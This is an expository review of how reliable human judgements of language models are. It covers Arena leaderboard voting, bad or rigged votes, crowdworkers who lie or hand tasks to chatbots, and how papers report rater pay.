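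Later checks on similar sites found better agreement. On BigCodeArena, people compare programs written by language models and can run them before voting. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers judged 470 of these comparisons again. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time (0.61 and 0.72 when corrected for chance), and with each other 83.2% of the time (0.67). Running a program exposes mistakes that a reader could miss, so these voters had an easier job than someone judging medical advice.

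*SciArena* (2025) describes a site for questions about scientific literature. Three of the researchers behind it reviewed 133 votes from the scientific community and judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% debatable and 9.0% wrong. This is a more lenient test than asking an expert to choose independently, because a reviewer may accept a vote that they would not have cast. Both sites attract specialists, so their results may not apply to votes by the general public on Arena.

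### Honest but not necessarily careful

Arena's visitors ask what they want to know and gain nothing by pretending to like an answer. They are not paid a bonus for agreeing with other raters, which could push them towards the popular choice, or paid per vote, which could make them hurry. Visitors who get bored can leave without voting, whereas a paid rater has to choose something to finish the task. Visitors may also be well placed to judge, since a programmer who asks about a bug can try the suggested fix.

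Unpaid voters gain nothing by reading carefully. Conversations in the 2024 data averaged only 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange. People who ask a question because they don't know the answer also have difficulty noticing a mistake that is stated confidently. Their honest votes are good evidence of which answer they liked, but weaker evidence of which was correct.

Some voters may have a stake in the result, because a high rank is good publicity for a developer. Arena also has a commercial interest, since it sells developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgements. Constantin says this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

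A developer can also benefit without influencing any votes. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some developers had privately tested many variants of a model on Arena and published only the best result. The paper appeared when the site had just over 3 million votes. If ten equally good variants have scores with a standard error of 5 points each, the highest score will be almost 8 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

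### How many bad votes it takes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested the effect of bad votes on the Arena ranking. They took 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and assumed every vote was sound. They then replaced some with random votes, like those careless visitors might cast, and recalculated the ranks of three models. In a separate test, they replaced votes with ones that always favoured the model being tested.

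| Model | Original rank | 10% random votes | 10% votes for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |

When 10% of the votes were random, one model rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. When only 1% were random, Mistral-7B fell two places and the other two did not move. Random votes do not favour any model, so these changes probably occurred because models in the middle of the ranking had similar scores. The three models' scores were already imprecise because the models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the contests.

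Arena now has many more votes for each leading model. According to 科技迷M, Claude Fable 5 had 27,189 votes and a margin of error of 5 points in early September 2026. If a tenth of careful votes became random, a 26-point lead would shrink to about 23 points, but the expected order would stay the same.

Votes that deliberately favour one model do more damage because they all push in the same direction. Collecting more votes does not help if the dishonest share stays the same. Suppose a model wins half of its contests when all votes are honest. If a tenth of the votes in its contests always went to it, it would win 55% of them and gain about 35 points, more than the 26 points that separated first place from tenth in November 2026.

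The 10% figure is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many real voters are careless, and their experiment does not show how many are dishonest.

Arena screens for bots, limits daily votes and looks for users with unusual voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues tested the last check on 25 users who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves, and on 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first 25 and wrongly flagged one normal user. In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues showed that automated votes could still get through. The researchers cast only ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

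Careless people are harder to identify than bots. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether a user's votes imply a sensible ranking of the models. But Arena's first 240,000 votes came from about 90,000 people, who cast fewer than three votes each on average, too few to rank the models.

Disagreement with other voters is not a reliable sign of carelessness either. Zhao and colleagues recruited four motivated computer science students and gave them unlimited time to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students judged the answers on five aspects, including reasoning and writing style. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

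Zhao and colleagues call such votes arbitrary but do not think a leaderboard should discard them, because an even split can mean that two models are equally good. They recommend asking voters for written reasons, which could make people think harder and help expose those who didn't read the answers. However, unpaid visitors might stop voting if they had to do more work.

### Services that recruit or reward their voters

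Several companies have offered alternatives to Arena, but only some of them pay for votes.

| Service | Voters | Reward | Are votes paid for? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Anyone | Free use of models | No | Running in November 2026 |
| HUMAINE | People recruited through Prolific in the UK and US | £9 an hour | Yes, as part of a longer task | Running in July 2026 |
| Showdown | Contributors to Scale AI's Outlier platform | Free use of models | No | Running in May 2026 |
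| Yupp | Anyone who signed up | Free use of models and crypto-based incentives | Yes, through the incentives | Closed |

HUMAINE belongs to Prolific, the recruitment platform. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 people recruited by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once, and then compared the models on five measures, including an overall winner. The median task took about 15 minutes, which works out at £2.25 in pay.

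Participants received the same pay whichever model they preferred, so they had no financial reason to misreport their opinion, but also none to read closely. Another language model monitored their messages and warned anyone who typed single words or repeated themselves. Participants were removed after three warnings, which happened to less than 1.6% of the sample. This check covers only what people write, so someone could ask thoughtful questions, ignore the replies and still pass.

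Showdown recruits its voters from Outlier, a platform where people do paid work for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, but it does not pay them to vote. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (2025), Gu, a product manager at Scale AI, writes that Outlier contributors can use a free chat app that occasionally asks them to compare two answers. They can skip any comparison or opt out altogether. Gu called participation "voluntary and unpaid" in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

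Showdown's design gives voters a small reason to choose well. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the conversation continues from whichever answer the user preferred, so someone who wants help with a real task has to work with the worse answer if they pick it. Before they see either answer, users also have to decide whether to skip, so they can't avoid only the difficult choices.

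Yupp, a crypto-incentivized evaluation platform launched in 2025, came closest to paying for the votes themselves. Its chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, said in the launch announcement that one user's feedback might be unreliable but that data from millions would create "powerful signals" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). However, more data would not correct a habit that many users share, and paying users for feedback gives them a reason to provide it quickly.

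Yupp closed less than a year after its launch, despite 1.3 million sign-ups. Its founders blamed weak demand and rapid changes in AI models, according to TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*. The closure is therefore not evidence that its votes were bad.

The companies' criticisms of Arena call for some caution because the companies sell alternatives to it. Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, say that Arena relies on a self-selected public and on superficial conversations. Gu says that popular leaderboards depend on hobbyists. Arena's founders acknowledged in 2024 that they expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers. But Showdown's voters are not typical of the public either, since 89% have been to college and their median age is 31. Neither company has shown that its voters read more carefully than Arena's.

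### Why the rankings differ

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena in early September 2026. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) lists three Google models and Claude Fable 5 as the leading group on HUMAINE in July. In May, Scale Labs listed three versions of Claude and GPT-5.2 Chat in joint first place on Showdown, but GPT-5.2 Chat was 11th on HUMAINE in July. New models arrive so often that even a two-month gap makes comparisons between these leaderboards unreliable.

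The services also attract different prompts. Fewer than 3% of the HUMAINE conversations that Bhatia describes were requests for technical help, while coding made up 12.4% of Showdown's prompts. The mix of prompts can greatly affect a model's win rate. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers to small samples of Arena prompts, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 97% of those about programming games but only 53% of those about films.

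Different voters also prefer different models. Petrova and colleagues found that Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over, although both groups earned the same hourly rate. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also finds substantial differences between groups of voters on Arena.

The same votes can produce different rankings, depending on how scores are adjusted. Showdown's users tend to prefer longer answers. A response 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI adjusts its scores for length, formatting and loading time. In September 2025 this moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. In Scale AI's later update, *SEAL Showdown*, the same model ranked first without the adjustment and 12th with it.

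HUMAINE adjusts for voters' demographics but not for the style of the answers, and its paid participants also ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Paid and unpaid voters seem to disagree about this model only if we compare Showdown's style-adjusted ranking with HUMAINE's, which is not adjusted for style. Because these leaderboards also differ in their prompts, voters, models and calculations, no difference between them can be attributed to payment.

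Showdown's volunteers ranked GPT-5 19th out of 22 entries. To find out why, Scale AI asked a separate group of annotators to write prompts specifically to test GPT-5 against 12 other models. GPT-5 won most of its decided contests against only one of them, o4-mini. The annotators' pay is not public and they used different prompts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. But people assigned to evaluate GPT-5 disliked it about as much as people who had voted voluntarily during their own conversations.

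## False claims and outsourced answers among paid participants

Paid participants can sometimes earn more by lying, whereas visitors to a chatbot leaderboard usually gain nothing by lying about which answer they preferred. Several experiments have measured how often paid participants lie. Since late 2022, they have also been able to get their answers from a chatbot and still be paid.

### Die rolls and impossible puzzles

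In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked people to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Nobody can prove that a particular person lied, because about one person in six rolls the most valuable number. But if half of a large group reports that number, many of them must be lying.

Suri, Goldstein and Mason used this method on Mechanical Turk in *Honesty in an Online Labor Market* (2011), paying more for higher numbers. Workers who reported a single roll averaged 3.91, while honest reports would average about 3.5. If a share s of workers claimed a six whatever they rolled, the average would be

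3.5 + 2.5s

An average of 3.91 makes s about 16%. If some workers exaggerated only a little, for example by reporting a two as a four, more workers must have lied.

Workers who reported 30 rolls averaged only 3.57. They may have realised that heavy lying is easier to spot over 30 rolls, since an honest person would average at least 4.5 in fewer than one in a thousand attempts.

*Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* used a test that can identify individuals who make false claims. About 2,400 participants were shown five grids and had 20 seconds on each to find two numbers that added up to exactly 10. The fifth grid had no solution, but participants earned a bonus of 10 cents, or 10 pence on Prolific, for each grid they said they had solved.

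A second experiment admitted only people with approval ratings of at least 95% and included two impossible grids. It also asked participants whether they wanted an invitation to a study that paid more, up to $15 an hour, but was limited to an age group that excluded them. A 30-year-old, for example, would read that the study was for people aged 35 to 44.

| Source of participants | Claimed to solve the impossible grid (first experiment) | Claimed to solve at least one of two (second experiment) | Falsely claimed to fit the better-paid study |
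|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 16% | 29% | 48% |
| CloudResearch | 45% | 31% | 55% |
| Mechanical Turk | 45% | 54% | 60% |
| Qualtrics | 22% | – | – |
| Dynata | 31% | – | – |

The researchers used CloudResearch's filter to exclude low-quality Mechanical Turk workers only in the second experiment. Three of the five researchers worked for Prolific, whose participants did best.

Some of the false claims were probably mistakes. A person in a hurry can add two numbers wrongly, and people who failed attention checks were more likely to make impossible claims. But even among participants who passed both attention checks in the second experiment, only 35% made no false claims. CloudResearch's participants also passed more attention checks than Prolific's but made more false claims. A developer who screens raters for attention will therefore still admit many who would lie for a small reward.

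### Pretending to qualify

Participants can also lie to get into a study. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies in which a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers misrepresented their demographics or the products they owned to qualify. Some inferred what to say after being turned away earlier. CloudResearch describes a job advertised as "for men only" in which 44% of entrants had consistently described themselves as female in the past.

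When few people qualify for a study, even a low rate of lying can make most of the participants impostors. Suppose a developer wants lawyers to judge legal answers, 2% of workers are lawyers, and 5% of the others would pretend to be. Out of 1,000 workers, 20 lawyers and 49 impostors would get in, so 71% of those admitted would be impostors. If half of all workers qualified and 5% of the rest lied, the share would be only about 5%.

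In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether payment causes this kind of lie. They invited a nationally representative sample of American adults to a one-minute survey about vaccines and randomly assigned 2,275 respondents to seven groups. Respondents in three groups qualified only if they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and those in another three only if they had not. The three groups in each set were offered $5, $10 and $20 respectively.

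The control group also earned $5, but anyone who had ever had any vaccine qualified, so its members had no reason to lie about getting a flu vaccine. In that group, 52.2% reported a recent flu vaccine.

| Payment | Reported a flu vaccine when they needed one to qualify | Reported a flu vaccine when it disqualified them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 63.1% | 46.5% | 16.6 points |
| $10 | 62.8% | 41.8% | 21.0 points |
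| $20 | 62.1% | 46.7% | 15.4 points |

The differences have a simple interpretation. Let v be the true share of people with a recent vaccine, and suppose that a share d of unqualified people lie in either direction. The two groups at each payment will then report

v + d(1 − v) and v − dv

Subtracting the second from the first gives d, so between 15% and 21% of unqualified people lied. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues calculated the two directions separately and found rates from 10.5% to 22.8%.

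The experiment also paid the control group, so it isolates the effect of making payment depend on the answer. Some people might have lied just to help the researchers, but there is little reason to think many did.

Raising the payment from $5 to $20 had no detectable effect, but the estimates are imprecise and compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 9 or 10. Because the invitation stated the amount, larger payments may also have attracted a different mix of people.

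### Asking a chatbot to write

Many studies set no rule about using chatbots, so participants who hand their work to one are not necessarily lying. But the researcher may believe that the answers came from a person.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed from summaries ChatGPT generated. The classifier labelled between 33% and 46% of the workers' 46 summaries as generated, depending on how strict the cutoff was.

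The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which supported the classifier's results. The classifier labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human. Of 13 summaries that involved pasting but shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled 10 as generated. These workers had probably pasted the text from a chatbot.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third of the summaries were generated. They then randomly assigned 720 more people to nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of request and three levels of difficulty.

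| Request | No barrier | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect: use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct: do not use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request together with either barrier cut the estimated use of language models by a little over 40%. Asking people to use their own words had no significant effect. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 people caught through strong evidence, such as text copied from ChatGPT's interface, admitted using a chatbot.

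Preventing the use of chatbots can make the answers worse. Generated summaries contained 40% of the abstract's important keywords, compared with 31% for human summaries. Among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, those by people who had been directly asked not to use chatbots contained fewer keywords. Perhaps some people who would otherwise have used a chatbot wrote poor summaries themselves.

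Suspected use of language models to answer surveys differs greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) paid people $1.25 to complete a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model for at least one written answer, based on pasting and other behaviour. Each group had about 50 people, all with approval ratings above 98%. Asking respondents not to use AI reduced the figure on Prolific to zero, but with groups this small, a drop from four suspected users to none could be chance. Disabling copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but also lowered the quality of the data.

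*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 said they had seen answers generated by a language model. This figure counts researchers, so it gives no estimate of how many workers or answers were involved.

The 44 researchers relied mostly on writing style and suspiciously fast completion to detect generated answers. Five used automatic detectors. After finding generated answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept at least some without special treatment.

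### How common outsourcing is

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed the behaviour directly in the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 studies completed between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers used a language model to check whether conversations during a study had supplied any of the answers.

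ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions. This is far below the rates in the summarising experiments, which used a task chosen because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. About 68% of the 408 people had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these people also used other AI services and the researchers did not have those records. It could also be lower across Prolific as a whole, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

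Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Others took part in a list experiment, which, like the die roll, hides each person's answer. They saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true. For each list, some people saw three ordinary statements and others saw the same three plus one about using AI. If the average count were 1.50 without the AI statement and 1.64 with it, the difference would imply that 14% had used AI. The researchers' actual estimate was roughly 14%.

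These answers are hard to reconcile with the chat histories. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it for a study, the total should have been at least 43%. The people with chat histories had completed over 1,700 studies each on average, so they had many opportunities to use it, but some of those surveyed had probably forgotten or preferred not to say, even anonymously.

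### Ratings that come from a chatbot

Most of this research is about writing, but 53% of the assisted submissions in the Prolific records involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Assisted choices and ratings therefore appeared in about 0.5% of all submissions. The rate might be higher for comparisons of model answers, because they take longer to read than most survey questions and are easy to paste into a chatbot.

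Generated ratings are harder to detect than generated summaries because a rating may be just a number, with no wording for a detector to examine. Prolific's optional detector for language-model answers covers only open-ended questions. A website can record when a rater copies text or leaves the page, but raters have innocent reasons for both, and some tools can read a page without copying.

The usual quality checks don't help much in detecting raters who use a chatbot. A chatbot can answer most attention checks and probably most easy golden questions, so these raters may look unusually conscientious and earn any bonus for passing.

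Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing raters with each other after accounting for the chatbot's own answers. Among pairs where the chatbot prefers answer A, careful raters will sometimes prefer B, and they will tend to do so on the same pairs. Raters who copy the chatbot and occasionally click at random will not show this pattern. The method requires raters to judge many of the same items and the developer to have labels from a chatbot similar to the one the raters used.

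Like raters who all choose the longer answer, raters who copy a chatbot can change which model wins. If a share a of the ratings comes from a chatbot that prefers model A with probability m, and people prefer it with probability p, model A's expected share is

(1 − a)p + am

Suppose 47% of people prefer model A to model B, but a chatbot picks A 80% of the time because of A's style. If raters outsource 1% of the ratings to the chatbot, A's share rises only to 47.3%. If they outsource 10%, it rises to 50.3%, and A wins even though most people prefer B. A developer with ten raters could easily reach 10%, since one rater who outsourced everything would be enough.

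The damage is worse when the developer is using human ratings to test an automatic judge. If the raters consult the same model, its measured agreement with people will partly be agreement with its own output. *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment where 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of whom saw a language model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make them faster, but moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against the assisted workers' labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than against those of unassisted workers.

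### Does pay cause the dishonesty?

The vaccine survey shows that people will lie about themselves when payment depends on it. Raters on fixed pay have little reason to lie about their preferences, but they can finish faster by using a chatbot.

In the Prolific records, better-paid studies were more likely to involve ChatGPT, even after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for study length. But researchers may pay more for difficult work, where a chatbot is more useful, so this does not show that higher pay encourages outsourcing. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk in Xu and Malkin's survey can't be due to the amount paid, which was the same on both platforms.

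Workers also risked little by using ChatGPT. Researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions that involved it, about the same rate as for other submissions. Even when the instructions had clearly prohibited AI, they paid for all 60 of the ChatGPT submissions that had a recorded payment decision.

Pay for accuracy creates different temptations depending on who measures it. If participants report their own success, as in the number puzzles, they can lie. If the researcher checks the answers, lying earns nothing, but using a chatbot may earn a bonus. A bonus for including important keywords, for example, would have favoured the generated summaries. When no correct answer exists and the bonus rewards agreement, raters may give insincere answers even without a chatbot.

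Students also lied for money in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment, where they could earn up to five Swiss francs by reporting a private die roll. About 39% were completely honest, and about 20% lied as much as they could. Others lied but did not claim the highest payment, perhaps to look honest. Because the reward was cash, the experiment doesn't show what students would do for course credit, though some of the Pennsylvania students did exploit the scoring rule when extra credit depended on their score. Researchers could test credit directly by letting a private die roll decide how much each student receives.

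The same test would not work with volunteers because they have nothing to gain from a false roll, but they can still save time by using a chatbot. Of the 155 researchers who voluntarily answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey about this problem, nine said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it, which the survey did not prohibit.

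## What studies disclose about compensation

Readers can only consider how a reward affected a set of ratings if the researchers state what the raters received, and many don't. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns and other open-ended text. Only ten (22%) stated the pay. Eight of those gave a price per item, from 5 cents to $2, which is hard to interpret without knowing how long an item took.

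Of the 45 papers, 32 did not report worker qualifications and 14 did not report the number of raters. Only 11 mentioned limiting the task to English-speaking countries or testing workers' English, although all the texts were in English. Only one reported how long workers actually spent on the task.

Later surveys and surveys in related fields found similar gaps. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) examined 17 papers in which people judged generated humour, irony or sarcasm. Five (29%) stated the pay, which ranged from about $9 to $20 an hour. None gave the raters' ages, although age affects how well people recognize sarcasm. *Standardizing Reporting of Participant Compensation in HCI* (Pater and colleagues, 2021) found that human-computer interaction researchers vary widely in how they pay participants and how they report the pay. *What and How Are We Reporting in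 HRI?* (2022) found that papers on human-robot interaction seldom reported compensation, or reported it with too little context.

More recent counts use looser criteria. Nearly all the studies in Kaur and colleagues' review of AI-assisted decisions gave some information about incentives, but the review covers a different field and counted any mention. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assesses papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, classes a paper as "paid" if it mentions an hourly rate, a gift card or course credit, or merely describes the annotators as professionals. It classes a paper as "free" if the annotators were unpaid volunteers, authors labelling their own data or students doing an assignment. These categories cannot show how many papers state an amount, or how students receiving course credit compare with people earning money.

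### Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers

Karpinska and colleagues also ran their own evaluation. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by a version of GPT-2 trained on such stories, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

The Mechanical Turk workers came from English-speaking countries, had approval rates above 90% and had completed at least 1,000 tasks. They earned 20 cents for one story or 35 cents for a pair. Three English teachers from the researchers' personal networks received $125 each for rating all 400 stories, and three more, hired on the freelancing site Upwork, received $175 each. The table gives the average score of the human stories minus that of the GPT-2 stories.

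| Raters in Karpinska and colleagues | Pay per story | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one story at a time (first day) | 20 cents | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Workers who saw both stories together | 17.5 cents | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers the researchers knew | 31 cents | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| Teachers hired on Upwork | 44 cents | 0.03 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 0.34 |

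Workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished human stories from GPT-2 stories. They rated the human stories 3.71 for relevance and the GPT-2 stories 3.44, while the first group of teachers gave them 3.82 and 2.54. The workers' ratings also varied by day. In one repeat of the human-story task with new workers, the relevance rating was 3.46, almost the same as for the GPT-2 stories.

Showing workers the human and GPT-2 stories together nearly tripled the gap in relevance ratings, mainly because workers lowered their rating of GPT-2 to 2.70. Workers who read only incoherent stories may start to rate them generously, and showing a human story next to each one corrects this.

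Agreement was poor among both workers and teachers. Corrected for chance, agreement on the four properties ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 among workers who rated the human stories on the first day, and from −0.01 to 0.25 among the first group of teachers. However, teachers agreed much more than workers did about the relevance of the GPT-2 stories (0.54, compared with 0.10). When two teachers met to re-rate the stories they had disagreed about most, in about 20% of cases one of them disagreed with their own earlier score.

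Some workers were not reading the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically took less than 40 seconds per story. Amazon's recorded times can be too long to reveal this, because they include the time between accepting a task and starting it. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds actually averaged 22.

The teachers earned more per story than the workers, which could partly explain their sharper judgements. But they were also trained in language teaching and had experience marking students' writing. Each teacher rated 400 stories, whereas most workers rated one or two, and the teachers said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale. To separate the effects of pay and expertise, the researchers would have had to randomly assign workers and teachers to a lower or higher pay rate and give everyone the same number of stories.

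The results hint that pay was not the main obstacle. Workers who saw both stories earned slightly less per story than those who saw one, yet were better at telling them apart. The Upwork teachers earned 40% more than the first group and reached similar conclusions about coherence and relevance. Both comparisons are between different groups of people, so they are weak evidence about the effect of pay.

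### What "above minimum wage" leaves out

An hourly rate depends on how researchers measure time. Karpinska and colleagues estimated that their workers earned at least $14 an hour, assuming each story took 50 to 55 seconds, but they measured averages of 135 seconds for human stories and 92 for GPT-2 stories. At 20 cents a story, those times work out to about $5.30 and $7.90 an hour, compared with a US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The averages are also unreliable because workers often accept several tasks, wait, and then submit them all at once. The least careful workers had the best hourly pay, since someone who took 13 seconds a story was earning about $55 an hour.

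Many researchers give only a comparison with the minimum wage. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) states that crowdworkers earned more than the US federal minimum and that experts earned over $30 an hour with "performance-based incentives". Its ethics statement does not explain what counted as good performance. In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026), annotators received "$11/hour above the federal minimum wage", which could mean $11 or $18.25 an hour.

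Studies are more useful when they report plain figures. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students at the University of California, Santa Barbara each spent about six hours checking answers and received a $75 gift card, the most their department allowed. That is about $12.50 an hour, above the federal minimum wage but below California's, which was $16.50 in 2025. The paper also reports that each student made 3,600 judgements, which works out to about six seconds per judgement. That may be enough time to compare a short answer with an answer key, but not to read two essays.

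Even an accurate rate for the task can leave out unpaid time. Suppose a study pays $2 for a task that the researchers expect to take 12 minutes, or $10 an hour. A rater who spends four minutes on an unpaid screening test and then 16 minutes on the task earns $6 an hour. If the researchers reject one submission in ten, the average falls to $5.40, and people who fail the screening test earn nothing. A rate based on the researchers' own speed, as in *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation*, may also be too low for newcomers.

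The rules for bonuses and rejections matter as much as the amount paid, because they can affect how raters answer. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a collection of judgements about how similar two news stories are, reports these rules in unusual detail. Annotators earned 26 cents for each accepted pair, at a time when Ukraine's minimum wage was $1.12 an hour. A quality check based on majority votes could reject their work, but they still received 15 cents if they had left a valid comment, and they could appeal. The payment therefore worked partly like a bonus for agreeing with the majority. An annotator who expected to be outvoted stood to lose 11 cents by answering honestly, even with a valid comment.

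*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test for language models, let people who supplied exam questions choose between money and co-authorship. The rate rose in steps from 50 to 70 cents a question, with bonuses for difficult formats and a wider range of subjects. If the higher rate applied to the whole batch, as the table of rates implies, a contributor with 800 questions would have earned $480 and one with 801 would have earned $520.65, before bonuses. Past 2,000 questions, an extra thousand added only $50. Contributors therefore had good reason to pad a batch of 790 questions and to stop at 2,000, which is useful to know when checking the quality of the questions.

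### Extra credit, volunteers and contractors

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, most participants saw two plans and chose the one they thought would help more, then received one of the two at random. They picked the more helpful plan barely more often than chance.

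Participants received either course credit or $1 a question. To earn the credit, students had five weeks to answer 25 questions, which took most of them about 30 minutes. Those who did not want to take part could do an assignment of equal difficulty instead, such as a coding exercise or a reading quiz. The researchers limited each question to 180 seconds, so they calculated that paid participants would earn at least $20 an hour. At the students' usual pace, a paid participant would have earned about $50 an hour.

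This is a good statement, detailed enough to reveal some problems. The time limit appears to cover only the solving, so someone who spent 30 seconds comparing plans and 168 seconds on the question would earn about $18 an hour. The 12 best performers in accuracy and speed each won an extra $50 for solving questions, but nothing rewarded a careful choice between plans. Since the choice did not affect which plan people received, they could make it carelessly without consequence unless they failed an attention check. Careless choices might therefore explain part of the gap between preference and helpfulness. The researchers excluded data from seven people who failed checks. In describing the payments, they do not say whether those people still received their money or credit, or how many participants received each kind of reward.

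The four raters in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) were Kruthof and three volunteers with graduate-level education or above, all unpaid. They checked 110 research proposals by language models for broken requirements, without knowing which model had written a proposal or under what conditions. Before starting, the volunteers were told that the risk was minimal, participation was voluntary and their individual ratings would be published anonymously. Kruthof's university did not require an ethics review for such a study.

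Readers benefit from knowing that the author was one of the raters, because an author has a stake in the result and knows what the study is meant to find. The raters did not see the conditions, but proposals written under pressure to improve contained more components (14.6 on average, compared with 9.7), so a rater who knew the study's purpose could sometimes have guessed the condition. Readers told only that the study used "four human raters" would have had no reason to consider this.

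A third statement, from *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), is a good example of how to report exclusions. In that study, 46 contractors with relevant degrees judged search results for $35 an hour, without review by an ethics board. A separate team handled recruitment and quality control, and could remove people for failing attention checks or agreeing too little with others. It removed one person. Schmidt and colleagues report that restoring that person's 14 reviews would have moved their main result from 72.4% to 72.3%, so the exclusion barely affected it. They do not say whether contractors were still paid for reviews that failed a check.

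### What checklists ask

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to attach a checklist and says it will reject papers without one before review. For research with human participants, authors must state whether the paper includes the full instructions, any screenshots and "details about compensation (if any)". Another question covers risks, whether the researchers disclosed them to participants, and ethics approval. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify each answer.

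A paper that answers "no" may still report what it paid. *UniDG* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which people rated generated images, answered "no" because it did not include the full instructions and screenshots. It did report the pay, about 60 yuan an hour, along with the typical time per task and each person's workload. Anyone counting "yes" answers would class it as less open than a paper that included screenshots and described the pay only as fair.

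NeurIPS also describes its minimum wage rule in two ways. The checklist refers to the country of the data collector, while the 2026 handbook refers to the region where the work takes place. If an American researcher hired people in Ukraine on the terms of *CrossNews-UA*, the workers would have to judge five pairs an hour to earn the Ukrainian minimum wage and 28 to earn the American one.

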